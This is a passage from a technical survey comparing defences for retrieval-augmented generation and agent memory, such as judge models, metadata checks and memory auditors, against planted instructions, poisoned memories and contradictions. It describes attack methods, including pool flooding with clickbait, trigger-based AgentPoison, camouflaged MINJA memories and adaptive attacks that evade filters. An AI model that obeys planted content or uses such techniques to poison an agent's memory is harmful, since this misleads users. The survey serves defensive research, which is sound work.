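An AUROC of 0.99 here means only that R − F is 0.98 at the judge's one working setting, not that the operator has other good settings to choose from. It is compatible with the 18.3% false-alarm rate because the AUROC compares attacks with all other retrieved passages, most of which are easier to tell from attacks than the harmless instructions are. The drop rule also uses the filler question, which the AUROC leaves out.

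An operator who can't accept the judge's 18.3% false alarm rate would have to change its prompt or average several runs, as Bista and colleagues did with GPT-4o. The judge is the better choice for an operator who can accept that rate, since Kev at 0.35 has more false alarms and more successful attacks, but Kev can also work at a false alarm rate of 2.2%.

### Other decision models

Kev's results don't hold for decision models in general. On the same pages, AUROC was 0.85 for Tev1-4B, 0.75 for Laya and 0.40 for Von, which is worse than guessing. Kev's AUROC also varied with the input. It was 0.94 on a page's HTML code and 0.87 on the plain text, perhaps partly because the HTML covered more of the page than a single passage of text did.

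*CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) tested another decision model, CLM-v0.1-8B, on public benchmarks for judges. It picked the better of two answers 47.5% to 59.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. In a test of recognising made-up content, it gave every item the same label. Laya also scored close to chance, although its limit on text length cut off much of the material. Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model the same size as CLM, scored 61% to 78%.

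One compromise is to let a small model decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a large judge. Nandakishore tried this with CLM. To keep at least 97% of the large judge's accuracy, the system had to send the judge 92 to 100% of the items, which saved almost nothing. This might work better with Kev on planted instructions, where the small model's scores are far more informative.

### Filtering before or after ranking

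Kev gave 96% of the generated clickbait articles a filler score above 0.7, compared with 1.2% of the original passages. Whether this helped depended on where Ghadamyari and Habibi placed the gate. The table shows answer accuracy, which was 84% when the pool had no clickbait.

| Gate, dropping above 0.5 | One third of the pool fake | Two thirds of the pool fake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 28% |
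| Only on the top ten | 78% | 23% |
| On the whole pool, before ranking | 84% | 83% |

The fake articles ranked well, so when they made up two thirds of the pool, they took 92% of the top ten places. A gate that could only remove documents from the top ten left almost none, and the answering model did slightly worse than with no gate. When the gate screened all 30 candidates before the top ten were chosen, the ten original passages could fill the list. When one third of the pool was fake, about half the top ten were original passages, and filtering only the top ten recovered most of the accuracy.

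Screening the pool took three checks for every document delivered. If a share c of the candidates is fake, a perfect gate has to check 10/(1 − c) of them to deliver ten good ones. That is 30 candidates when two thirds are fake and 100 when nine tenths are, which would take Kev about 2.3 and 7.6 seconds if it checked them one after another. The pool in the experiment was small and contained exactly ten original passages, but with a large collection, an operator wouldn't know in advance how far down the ranking to look. Checking documents when they enter the index avoids this problem.

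### Contradictions nobody planted

Documents written in good faith can also mislead a model when they contradict each other. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) turned headings in Australian consumer medicine leaflets into questions and retrieved medical abstracts from different years to answer them. Contradictions between very similar abstracts made the models' answers less accurate and less consistent.

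Checking 20 retrieved documents for contradictions can mean comparing 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) therefore gave a judge model the whole set in one call and asked whether it contained conflicting information. They built 1,867 sets from encyclopedia passages and had the language model Claude 3 Sonnet write the contradictions. Some contradictions were within one document, some were between two, and the rest were conditional, meaning that a third document makes two others incompatible. For example, one document could say that a family always spends its winter holiday in the tropics, another that it skis every winter, and a third that it takes only one holiday a year.

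The table shows the two best results. The figures for conditional contradictions and false alarms follow from the overall scores.

| | Number of sets | Claude 3 Sonnet, reasoning step by step | Llama 3.3 70B, answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: within one document | 491 | 45% | 33% |
| Recall: between two documents | 356 | 83% | 89% |
| Recall: conditional, three documents | 320 | about 44% | about 45% |
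| False alarms: no contradiction | 700 | about 5% | about 8% |

The judges rarely raised false alarms but missed almost half of the contradictions. Their accuracy was 71% and 68%. A judge that always answered "yes" would have scored 62.5%, and the other six combinations of model and prompt that Gokul and colleagues tried scored below that. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's recall from 30% to 57% but cut Llama's from 54% to 20%.

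The low score on conditional contradictions may reflect the test more than the judges. Two human annotators found a contradiction in only 17 of 40 such sets, compared with 84 of 100 sets labeled with other types of contradiction. In Gokul and colleagues' main example, the first two documents are identical, so a third can't make them incompatible.

Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reduced the number of comparisons instead. When a document enters their system, a search finds similar passages in other files, and the judge (GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024) compares each one with the new passage. In their main test, this took fewer than one comparison per passage. A person then decides which version to keep.

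The judge's recall depended heavily on the material. It found 94% of the contradictions between short, simple sentences. In PDF documents where the researchers had replaced some answers with wrong ones, it found 79%, and 95% of its flags were correct. It found 67% of a set of real contradictions from Wikipedia, including 75% of the explicit ones and 54% of those that required reasoning. The search step would have failed to pair up some of these passages, so the complete system would have caught 59.5% of the Wikipedia contradictions.

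GPT-4o-mini's confidence scores were no more useful for tuning than those of the large judges in the gate tests. Its confidence was at least 0.85 for every contradiction it reported in the sentence tests, so Zahweh and colleagues' threshold of 0.40 never changed a verdict.

Zahweh and colleagues also used a second judge, with a prompt intended to be stricter, to compare the top five passages for each question. When a passage grew from one claim to six, this judge's recall fell from 86% to 52%, while the recall of the judge used at indexing stayed near 85%. They attribute the fall to the second prompt, which made the judge compare only one pair of claims.

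Catching the contradictions had little effect on the final answers. Of 500 questions about the PDF documents, 200 concerned passages in which the answer had been replaced. For these 200, the check at indexing reduced how often the answering model received a wrong passage from 85% to 18%. Accuracy rose only from 61.0% to 63.5%, a change that could be chance. With a clean collection, it was 66.5%. Even without the check, the answering model had seldom repeated the wrong answer. The experiment assumed that a reviewer always kept the right version.

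### Real contradictions in Wikipedia

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) looked for contradictions that nobody had marked in advance. Its system, CLAIRE, takes a single fact, searches Wikipedia for evidence against it and scores it for inconsistency. CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly sampled facts, and people confirmed 23 of these, so at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. About half of the flags were correct, compared with 95% in the PDF test, partly because contradictions are much rarer in Wikipedia.

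Semnani and colleagues also compiled a set of 955 facts, about a third of them inconsistent. The best automatic system had an AUROC of 0.75 on the half used for testing. Of the contradictions, 55% involved numbers, and 23% involved two figures that differed by only one, often in a date.

Small differences in numbers cause both missed corruption and false alarms. The judge that Zahweh and colleagues used at indexing typically missed passages that were identical except for one name or number. It detected the difference but classed it as unimportant. CLAIRE sometimes flagged figures that differed only because of rounding. It also confused people or places with the same name and compared facts about different periods. Prompting a judge to overlook small differences would prevent some of these false alarms, but would probably also make it miss wrong dates.

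A comparison of two models shows that all-or-nothing scores are worse for ranking facts. CLAIRE correctly classified 76.5% of the facts in the other half of the test set with GPT-4o and 76.3% with o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. But AUROC was 0.81 with GPT-4o and only 0.68 with o3-mini, which rarely gave a score between 0.1 and 0.9. GPT-4o's ranking would be much more useful to someone with time to check only the most suspicious facts.

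CLAIRE was more useful as an aid to human reviewers. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 65% more inconsistencies per hour with it than with search engines and chatbots, though the group was very small.

### Verdicts that depend on a supplied text

A judge that checks a claim against a document has to rely on the document instead of its own general knowledge. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench to test this. The benchmark has 2,000 pairs of answers, each with the text the answers should rely on, and the judge has to pick the better answer in each pair. Its eight parts cover question answering and summarising. The judge should consider, in order, whether an answer rightly attempts or declines the question, whether the text supports it, whether it is complete, and whether it is concise.

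The order in which a judge reads two answers can change its verdict, so Xu and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if the judge was right both times. Random guessing would score 25% by this measure. The best of their 20 models, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%.

*RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) later reported 75.2% accuracy with a 24-billion-parameter model trained on 4,000 pairs of answers based on retrieved documents. The model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers doesn't matter and guessing gives 50%.

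| What makes the better answer better | o1 (guessing: 25%) | Trained scorer (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a question that the text can answer | 96.0% | 92.4% |
| Declines a question that the text can't answer | 48.4% | 81.6% |
| The text supports it (questions) | 84.4% | 87.2% |
| The text supports it (summaries) | 59.2% | 75.6% |
| More complete (questions) | 48.4% | 65.6% |
| More complete (summaries) | 63.7% | 65.3% |
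| More concise (questions) | 15.3% | 76.5% |
| More concise (summaries) | 27.0% | 57.0% |
| All pairs | 55.3% | 75.2% |

The overall gap of 20 points exaggerates the improvement. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfection is 100, o1 scores about 40 and the trained model about 50. The tests of support and declining matter most for a gate, because they require the judge to notice what a text does and doesn't establish. When the text couldn't answer a question, o1 chose the refusal over a made-up answer in both presentation orders less than half the time.

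Training on suitable examples helps only if the examples include the source text. When Coman and colleagues trained the same model on the answers alone, its score fell to about 57%, not far above guessing.

Some of the correct verdicts in the original benchmark may have been correct for the wrong reason. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read six judges' explanations and assess whether each judge had used the right criterion. Counting a verdict as correct only if it also rested on the right criterion lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average. Judges also did worse on longer texts, and answer length mattered more than source length. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better.

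### Combining several signals

In August 2026, *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that combines several warning signs for each document: suspicious phrases, odd formatting, contradictions between the document's two halves, contradictions with the other retrieved documents, and subject matter that is unusual compared with the rest. To check for contradictions, the system uses a small language model that only classifies whether one text supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another.

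The system turns the signals into a probability that each document is poisoned, then takes an average P in which more relevant documents count for more. After the main model has written its answer, the system calculates a Trust Index:

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F measures how well the documents support the answer and C how well they agree with one another. If T is below 0.5, the system flags the case. By itself, this formula could never flag a poisoned document when F and C are both perfect, because T would still be 0.75 at P = 1. Giri and colleagues therefore multiply T by a penalty when P exceeds 0.7:

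1 − 0.4(P − 0.7)/0.3

For example, if T is 0.59 and P is 0.9, the penalty reduces T to 0.43 and the system flags the case. If P is above about 0.96, the system flags the case regardless of F and C.

The experiments tested the system on general-knowledge questions and on 40 rules for writing secure software. Its recall depended mainly on how visible the change to the document was.

| Change to the document | Recall, general questions | Recall, secure-coding rules |
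|---|---|---|
| Added instruction | 100% | 100% |
| Added contradiction | 53% | 0% |
| Misleading qualifiers | 20% | 0% |
| Replaced name or value | 0% | 58% |
| Mixture of changes | 40% | 8% |

The 58% is less impressive because the reported precision implies that the system also flagged 17 of 68 clean cases in that test, or 25%. With a mixture of changes, it raised no false alarms in either setting. Each test on general questions had only 15 poisoned cases, so the 40% represents six cases, and the true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 64%. Giri and colleagues also counted a poisoned document as missed even when the search step had not retrieved it, which may understate recall.

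Combining the signals brought no clear gain. In the mixed test on general questions, the poison score alone caught eight of the 15 cases with two false alarms. The full Trust Index caught six with no false alarms, and removing the penalty reduced the number caught to two.

Hedged answers lower F, so the main model's writing style also affected the result. When Giri and colleagues switched from Llama 3.3 70B to Qwen 3.5 35B, whose answers were wordier and more cautious, false alarms rose from 0 to between 21 and 23 out of 85. Setting a separate threshold for each model partly fixed this. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims, the system was right 73% of the time, while trusting every document would have been right 85% of the time. The checks added almost 15 seconds per question on an ordinary processor.

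### How the test material affects the figures

Most of these studies used corrupted material made by researchers or their models, which can contain accidental clues. Kumar and Sahaym found that at least eight of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed used planted passages containing the target question word for word. In five others, length or repetition distinguished the planted passages. For one of these, word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.999. Kumar and Sahaym also removed the copied question from one widely used set of passages and retested a published filter called RAGuard. The search step still retrieved 93% of the passages for their target questions, but the share that RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%.

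Ghadamyari and Habibi partly accounted for this by having a language model rewrite their instructions in four ways, and they also tested an attacker who could see Kev's scores. Most of the rewritten instructions no longer worked, succeeding in 7.6% of cases on average with no defence. Adding the gate to the mitigations cut attack success by 58% with the original wording, but by only 41% with the rewrites (from 2.9% to 1.7%). Too few rewrites worked to show how well the gate would work against many different instructions that models do follow.

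False-alarm rates also depend on the choice of clean text. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports tests of judges that screen text before it enters an agent's memory. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, had false-alarm rates of 4.1%, 0.4% and 0.1% on three collections of harmless text. Kev's 2.2% rate was measured on eight templates of harmless instructions, and it might be quite different on a company's manuals or support emails.

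When a language model also scores the outcome, it can make the same mistakes as the judge under test. In *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of records of AI agents at work, a language model reviewed the examples. It approved 90% of the ordinary harmless records but only six of the 1,500 harmless records chosen as hard cases, although a program had confirmed that the labels in all of them followed the required structure. The researchers concluded that the reviewer was measuring how suspicious a record looked, and they did not use its verdicts to filter the collection.

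Ghadamyari and Habibi relied less on such scoring for attacks, which they counted with a program. A language model then reviewed the successes in their main results and found that 93.5 to 95.5% were genuine. However, another model, Qwen3-235B, judged whether ordinary answers were relevant, and it saw only the question and the answer. It rated about 86% of the answers relevant but found that only about half agreed with the top-voted human answers. Many of the forum questions asked for opinions, so even that comparison is a rough measure of how many answers were correct.

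## Experiments on memory entries judged one at a time

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), a collection of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, tested how well language models detect poisoned plans that agents retrieve from memory when they start a task. On average, the detectors missed 66% of the poisoned plans. *ASB* describes false alarms as the smaller problem. It attributes the misses to the detector being a separate model, which may not have understood how the agent reasoned or how its task was organised.

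Those detectors are two years old. In tests published in 2026, recall ranged from 0% to 100%, and the use of newer models explains only part of that range. The wording of the planted entries and the information the judge receives with them each seem to matter at least as much.

### One-word verdicts in MemShield

MemShield, which Deshmukh and colleagues presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, checks memories when an agent retrieves them, four at a time. The team tested it on all 48 combinations of four openly released models, three retrieval programs and four sets of questions. Each combination had 30 clean batches of memories and 60 batches containing planted ones.

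The judge's prompt tells the model to act as an auditor of agent memory. It includes one entry, along with the entry's writer, date and context label (such as the session it came from), and asks whether the entry is malicious. The model must answer with only YES (malicious) or NO (benign), so it can't reason first. A program then reads the probability that the model gave to YES, and the highest of the four probabilities is the batch's score. The judge flags the batch if this score exceeds a threshold, which the conformal method sets from clean batches.

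The prompt offers two labels and then asks for yes or no, without stating that YES means malicious. Most models would probably guess the meaning, but a clearer question might have produced better scores.

| Model | Judge alone: recall | Metadata alone: recall | Both: recall | Both: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 99% | 99% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31% | 99% | 99% | 12.2% |
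| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 99% | 99% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 99% | 99% | 10.6% |

The judge failed in two ways. Mistral-7B gave nearly every entry a YES probability close to 1, including the clean ones. The threshold therefore rose to 1.0, which no score can exceed, and the judge flagged nothing. An operator would notice this while setting the threshold, before any attack. Llama-3.1-70B had a usable threshold but rarely scored a planted entry above it. It caught half as many batches as the 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, so using a larger model did not help. These figures slightly overstate the judge's ability, since every poisoned batch held at least two planted entries and one high score was enough to flag the batch.

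### Metadata first, then the judge

MemShield adds a first tier that ignores what the memories say. It computes three numbers between 0 and 1 for each batch:

- Burst: the share of pairs of memories written close together in time.
- Writer overlap: 1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of memories.
- Context overlap: the largest share of memories with the same context label.

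A logistic function turns a weighted sum of the three into one score. The first tier flags a batch if its score is above the 95th percentile of scores for clean batches.

In Deshmukh and colleagues' example, a user asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich. The right answer is no, and the attacker wants the agent to say yes. The agent retrieves four memories. Three are notes with the wrong answer, written by one writer in one session at two-second intervals. The fourth is a genuine definition from a wiki. Of the six possible pairs, three are close in time, so burst is 3/6 = 0.50. There are two writers for four memories, so writer overlap is 1 − 2/4 = 0.50. Three of the four memories share a session, so context overlap is 3/4 = 0.75. The overall score is 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, so the system flags the batch without calling the judge.

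Harmless notes can produce the same three numbers. If a user tells an assistant three things about a trip in one conversation, the notes will have the same writer and session and will be dated within a few minutes of each other. An operator whose clean notes often look like this would need a higher threshold and would catch fewer corrupted ones.

Deshmukh and colleagues report that the first tier saves 67.8% of the judge calls, and they describe the judge as reserved for borderline batches. In their published algorithm, however, every batch that the first tier doesn't flag goes to the judge. The saving is thus the share of batches that the first tier flags, and two thirds of the test batches were poisoned. With 99% of the 60 poisoned batches flagged and 5% of the 30 clean ones, the share is

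(59.4 + 1.5) / 90 = 67.7%

which is almost exactly the reported figure. In ordinary use nearly all batches are clean. The first tier would then settle about 5% of them, and the judge would have to read the rest.

Deshmukh and colleagues state in their abstract that the system's false-alarm rate stays within the conformal limit of about 8.2%, which is the target of 5% plus 1/31 for a calibration set of 30. Their slides, however, give an average of 9.6%, with rates above 10% in 23 of the 48 combinations. The conformal limit covers only the judge. The first tier has its own threshold, which about 5% of clean batches exceed by design, and a batch is flagged if either tier flags it. The limit for the whole system is therefore the sum of the two, about 13%. Mistral-7B's judge flagged nothing, so its 6.4% false-alarm rate must have come from the first tier's metadata check.

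For the other three models, the judge appears to have added three to six points of false alarms and almost no recall, because the metadata alone caught 99%. The judge would matter more against an attacker who hides the pattern. When the simulated attacker concealed one of the three signals, the system's recall fell to 73% or 87%, depending on the signal. When the attacker concealed all three, recall fell to 47%.

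MemShield doesn't cover attacks that plant a single entry, because there is no other planted entry to share its writer or session. This excludes the attack Pulipaka and colleagues studied, in which one document plants one false memory.

### Tests in which the judge did well

Pulipaka and colleagues tested a judge that checks documents earlier, before the assistant reads them. They planted one passage in each of 900 documents, using 20 templates. Ten templates were attempts to change the assistant's memory, and ten were general attempts to override its instructions. Five open models then had to decide whether a document contained planted instructions and, if so, quote the passage's beginning and end. A program can then use those quotes to cut out the passage and keep the rest of the document.

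| Scanner | Recall | Passage located |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 99.9–100% | 95.5–98.5% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 97.9–99.8% | 92.1–96.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.8–97.0% | 63.8–74.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.8–88.0% | 47.8–60.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 67.5–85.5% | 34.2–47.0% |

The ranges cover three sets of documents, and no scanner raised a false alarm on any of them. The best scanner located 96.6% of the passages on average. A quotation counted as correct if its similarity to the true beginning or end was above 0.5, so deleting text based on it could still leave some planted text behind. The two smallest models often detected an attack but couldn't locate it, so an operator would have to discard the whole document.

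In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge memory entries just before an agent stored them. The model returned a verdict and a confidence score for each entry. For each of three published attacks, it judged 20 planted entries and 50 clean ones. It made no mistakes, but with so few entries, its true recall on any one attack could still be as low as 83% and its false-alarm rate as high as 7%.

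The judge took about 1.2 seconds per entry. That delay is manageable when an assistant saves an occasional note, but screening an existing store of 1,000 entries one by one would take 20 minutes. Gowda's own detector takes about a millisecond. It measures how close a new entry is in meaning to users' recent questions, because a planted entry must be close to a question for the agent to retrieve it. At its standard setting, it caught 40% of the entries from one attack and 20% from another, with no false alarms. Gowda suggests running the fast detector on every entry and sending borderline ones to the language model.

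### Commands and plain falsehoods

Gowda attributes the perfect score to the explicit commands in the planted entries, such as an order to override all safety checks. The clean entries were reminders, appointments, preferences and facts, so a judge could separate the two groups by tone. Gowda expects such a judge to fail when an attacker puts the same request in harmless-sounding language, but did not test this.

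Overt wording probably helped the document scanners too. Their tests used fixed templates rather than the optimised attack that planted so many memories in the main experiments. Pulipaka and colleagues note that the two strongest scanners located the memory templates more easily than the general ones, because an explicit request to update the user's profile has clear boundaries.

*Utility Under Attack* provides the most direct evidence, because it reports results for the same screen on both hidden instructions and false memories. The four-stage screen checks everything that an agent is about to store. It caught 83.2% of hidden instructions and flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts full of suspicious words, but it let through all 360 false memories that were worded as ordinary conversation. In one of them, the assistant tells a user who has 20 Spotify playlists that they have 15.

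These false memories made up 1.2% of the store, yet they cut the agent's accuracy on a standard memory test from 85% to 30%. They are claims about private facts, which a judge can't check from the text alone, so better detection of commands would not help.

General knowledge should have been enough to judge the claim about the Reuben sandwich, though, and MemShield's judges still did poorly. One possible reason is that the prompt asked whether an entry was malicious. A model may recognize that a claim about a sandwich is false without classifying it as malicious. Other possible reasons are that the models were weak and weren't allowed to reason. The experiment can't show which of these explanations is right.

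### Newer models as auditors

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, used two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, as auditors. An auditor reads the memories an agent has just retrieved and returns a cleaned version, under instructions to remove manipulative, toxic or logically incoherent content and keep legitimate information.

Liu and colleagues tested the auditors against two attacks that Gowda had used. AgentPoison plants memories that take effect when a trigger phrase appears, and MINJA plants them through ordinary-looking requests. The tests used two agents, one that answered questions about two collections of intensive-care records, eICU and MIMIC-III, and one that answered yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, a general-knowledge set. The table shows attack success without and with the auditor.

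| Attack and task | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, eICU | 100% → 100% | 62.5% → 47.1% |
| AgentPoison, MIMIC-III | 100% → 37.6% | 37.5% → 2.4% |
| AgentPoison, StrategyQA | 60.0% → 21.5% | 80.0% → 65.5% |
| MINJA, eICU | 90.7% → 72.7% | 62.5% → 100% |
| MINJA, MIMIC-III | 63.4% → 65.3% | 66.7% → 4.2% |
| MINJA, StrategyQA | 90.8% → 0% | 45.6% → 20.8% |

The auditor brought attack success below 5% in three of the twelve cases. In three others, attack success stayed the same or rose. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Several of the figures for Claude on eICU without a defence, such as 62.5% and 83.3%, match fractions of 24, which suggests they are based on only 24 questions.

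The results also depended on the retriever. After auditing, AgentPoison succeeded in 6.5% of Claude's StrategyQA cases with a second retriever, compared with 65.5% with the first. Without an auditor, the rates were much closer, at 61% and 80%. An operator could therefore learn little about how well an auditor would work in one system from how well it worked in another.

With the first retriever, accuracy on ordinary questions rose in all six AgentPoison cases but fell in three of the six MINJA cases, by up to 11 points, perhaps because the auditor removed or rewrote useful memories. With the second retriever, accuracy fell on both sets of medical records, by 3 to 24 points.

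GPT-4o-mini, an older model, had caught every MINJA entry in Gowda's test. One test counted flagged entries and the other counted successful attacks, but the wording of the entries is a likely explanation for the different results. Gowda's entries contained commands, while Liu and colleagues describe MINJA's memories as camouflaged to resemble the agent's normal material. Those memories contain little that is manipulative, toxic or incoherent, so the auditors may have followed their instructions correctly and still left them in place.

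The auditor did much better in a test with several cooperating agents, one of which received false information. The group completed 90.0% of its tasks with the auditor and 70.7% without it. Liu and colleagues' own method reached 93.0%. Their method adds small random changes to each memory's embedding and gradually reduces the influence of memories that react abnormally. In the twelve cases above, the method left attack success at 12% or less. It took 178 seconds and about 46,000 tokens for ten questions, compared with 214 seconds and about 64,000 tokens for the auditor.

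### Asking who wanted the memory

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried having the assistant itself check whether the user had requested a memory. They added instructions to its prompt to save something only if the user's typed message asks for it. A language model wrote and repeatedly improved these instructions. For memories about how the assistant talks, the optimised attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 1.2% with GPT-5.5 and from 95.0% to 6.2% with Kimi K2.6. When users did ask for something to be saved, the six assistants still saved something in 419 of 420 cases.

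When the team let the attack adapt to the new instructions, its success rate rose again, to 15.2% with GPT-5.5 and 64.6% with Kimi K2.6, but stayed at zero with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

When a separate memory manager decides what to save, the choice of model strongly affects how often it saves planted memories. Pulipaka and colleagues gave the same poisoned conversations to five small models acting as managers. Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the planted memory in 24% of 420 cases, DeepSeek V4 Flash in 26%, GPT-5.4-nano in 36%, Qwen3.6-Flash in 56% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 64%. The managers receive only the user's question and the assistant's reply, which don't show whether a preference in the reply came from a document. The two managers with the lowest rates often saved nothing in borderline cases. The comparison didn't measure how many real preferences they would lose as a result.

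### Honest mistakes and a verdict that stays with the memory

Agents also corrupt their own memory. Suppose a web agent filters a table, successfully edits the first row, and stores "edit the first row after filtering" as advice. If the next table is sorted differently, an agent that follows this advice edits the wrong row. In August 2026, Wang, Dong and colleagues built *MemGuard*, a system to address such mistakes. It is unrelated to A-MemGuard, which compares memories with one another.

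After each task, a language model called the verifier reads the task, the log of what the agent did, its final output and any feedback the agent could see, such as test results and error messages. The verifier doesn't see the benchmark's hidden grades. It rates four things from 1 to 5: whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the actions were valid, and whether the lesson would hold elsewhere. Instead of taking one rating for each, the system uses the probability p(v) that the verifier gives to each rating v:

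score = Σ p(v) × (v − 1)/4

If the verifier gives 60% to a rating of 4 and 40% to a rating of 5, the score is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.85. The reward is the average of the four scores. This scoring is finer-grained than the large judges' all-or-nothing answers in the document tests.

The verifier may check the log twice more, once for evidence and once for risks, when the reward is in or near the range from 0.45 to 0.65 or the four scores disagree. A new memory becomes active only if its reward is at least 0.70 and the verifier's confidence is at least 0.60. The system rejects other memories, keeps them as provisional, or turns them into warnings. For example, a failed attempt to edit a table could become a warning to verify the row's identifier first.

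MemGuard then stores the verdict with the memory, recording the reward, the confidence, a label (success, failure or uncertain) and the time of the check. Entries with better verdicts rank higher when the agent searches its memory. The verdicts also help the system choose which memory to keep when two recommend different actions for similar situations, and which memories to summarise or archive when the store is full.

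Wang and colleagues tested MemGuard with four models as agents on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0), software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) and two sets of web tasks. The figures below are averages over the four models. ReasoningBank is an earlier memory system that stores lessons from successes and failures. The "verdict used once" column shows results for a control that filters new memories and then discards the verdict.

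| Benchmark | No memory | ReasoningBank | Verdict used once | MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 58.3% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 65.2% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 74.0% | 77.8% | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| WebArena | 43.2% | 49.4% | 53.0% | 55.6% |
| Mind2Web (steps) | 39.7% | 43.3% | 44.7% | 48.0% |

MemGuard did best with every model on every benchmark. On three of the four benchmarks, most of its advantage over ReasoningBank was beyond what the one-time filter achieved. Wang and colleagues credit the stored verdicts, but MemGuard also merges duplicates, keeps warnings separate and archives old entries, so the comparison tests all of these features together. A narrower test replaced the full verdict with just the label and confidence, which lowered scores by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

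The verifier's error rate was high compared with those in the tests with planted commands. Wang and colleagues compared 51,896 of its decisions about task completion with the benchmarks' own grades. It accepted 9.3% of the failed attempts as successes, a recall of about 91% if a failed attempt counts as corrupted. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 88.1%, so it must have rejected roughly 15% of the successful attempts. Losing these did little visible harm, probably because the agents had many other chances to learn the same lessons.

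In an audit of 60 failed attempts that the verifier had accepted, later checks kept 38 from becoming active memories. When Wang and colleagues randomly corrupted 30% of the verifier's labels, MemGuard lost up to 2.6 points less than the one-time filter. They give no assurance about errors that an attacker provokes.

MemGuard used 1,000 to 2,500 more tokens per task than an agent without memory and took 5 to 15 seconds longer. It used 3,000 to 8,400 fewer tokens than ReasoningBank and took 6.5 to 19 seconds less, because the agents needed fewer steps. In a run of 2,294 software issues, MemGuard's solve rate was 3 percentage points higher than ReasoningBank's overall, and the gap was wider in the later parts of the run.

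## Experiments that compare memories with one another

A note that tells an assistant to prioritise urgent-looking emails can do harm when a phishing email arrives, but it looks like ordinary advice, so a judge that reads it alone has little reason to reject it. A-MemGuard, which Wei and colleagues released in 2025 and published at ICML in 2026, compares memories instead. For each question, it works out what the agent would do based on each retrieved memory, and it drops the memories that lead to different actions from the rest. This can expose a note that looks harmless by itself, if most of the memories retrieved with it are sound.

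### From memories to reasoning paths

A-MemGuard starts from the K memories that the agent retrieves for a question. Wei and colleagues used four. The agent's model takes each memory mᵢ separately, together with the question and the current conversation, and explains how it would get from that memory to an answer. It then reduces the explanation to a path, a chain of things (e) joined by relations (r):

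ρᵢ = e₁ –r₁→ e₂ –r₂→ … → e_L

The path drops most of the wording and keeps the logic. A scoring function S then measures how far each path departs from the full set of paths, P:

sᵢ = S(ρᵢ, P)

A-MemGuard keeps a memory if this divergence score is no higher than a threshold τ. With M_r for the retrieved memories, the validated set is

M_val = {mᵢ ∈ M_r : S(ρᵢ, P) ≤ τ}

and the agent plans its answer from these memories alone.

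Suppose the phishing email is the account warning from the earlier example, which asks for a password. The employee asks the assistant which email to deal with first, and the assistant retrieves four memories, one of them planted. The formula doesn't specify how to calculate S. A simple choice for each path is the share of the other three paths that disagree with it about whether the email should come first.

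| Memory | Path | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always prioritise urgent-looking emails (planted) | warning → looks → urgent → goes → first | 3/3 |
| IT announces account changes only on the staff portal | warning → came by → email → so → report it | 1/3 |
| In March the user reported an email asking for a password | warning → asks for → password → so → report it | 1/3 |
| The user answers clients before anyone else | warning → is not from → a client → goes → lower down | 1/3 |

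With τ at 0.5, A-MemGuard drops the planted note and keeps the other three, although nothing in the note looks suspicious. This works only if the other memories are relevant to the email. If they had recorded the user's lunch orders, their paths would not have contradicted the note.

### The judge and the store of lessons

In the experiments, a language model replaced the numerical score. Wei and colleagues describe a judge that writes a consensus plan from all the paths, then answers yes or no on whether each path agrees with it. In the simpler prompt they published, the judge sees the question and all the paths together and decides whether each path is consistent and safe, so it can also reject a path for its content. The safety check seems to matter little, since removing it raised attack success in one test only from 36.2% to 38.3%.

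Wei and colleagues also tried two numerical scores on a task with health records. The first was the distance between a path's embedding and the average embedding of all the paths. At five thresholds, attack success stayed between 72% and 100%, and accuracy was around 50%. The second grouped similar paths and flagged any that belonged to no group. Two settings brought attack success below 35% but lowered accuracy to about 40%. The language model did better and needs no threshold, but if it raises too many false alarms, an operator can adjust only the prompt.

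A-MemGuard saves the path of each dropped memory in a separate store, as a lesson. Before the agent acts, the system turns the agent's plan into a path and searches for similar lessons. If it finds any, it adds them to the prompt with a warning not to repeat these mistakes, and the agent revises its plan. In the email example, the lesson would be the path from "looks urgent" to "goes first", which could help if the same advice came back in different words.

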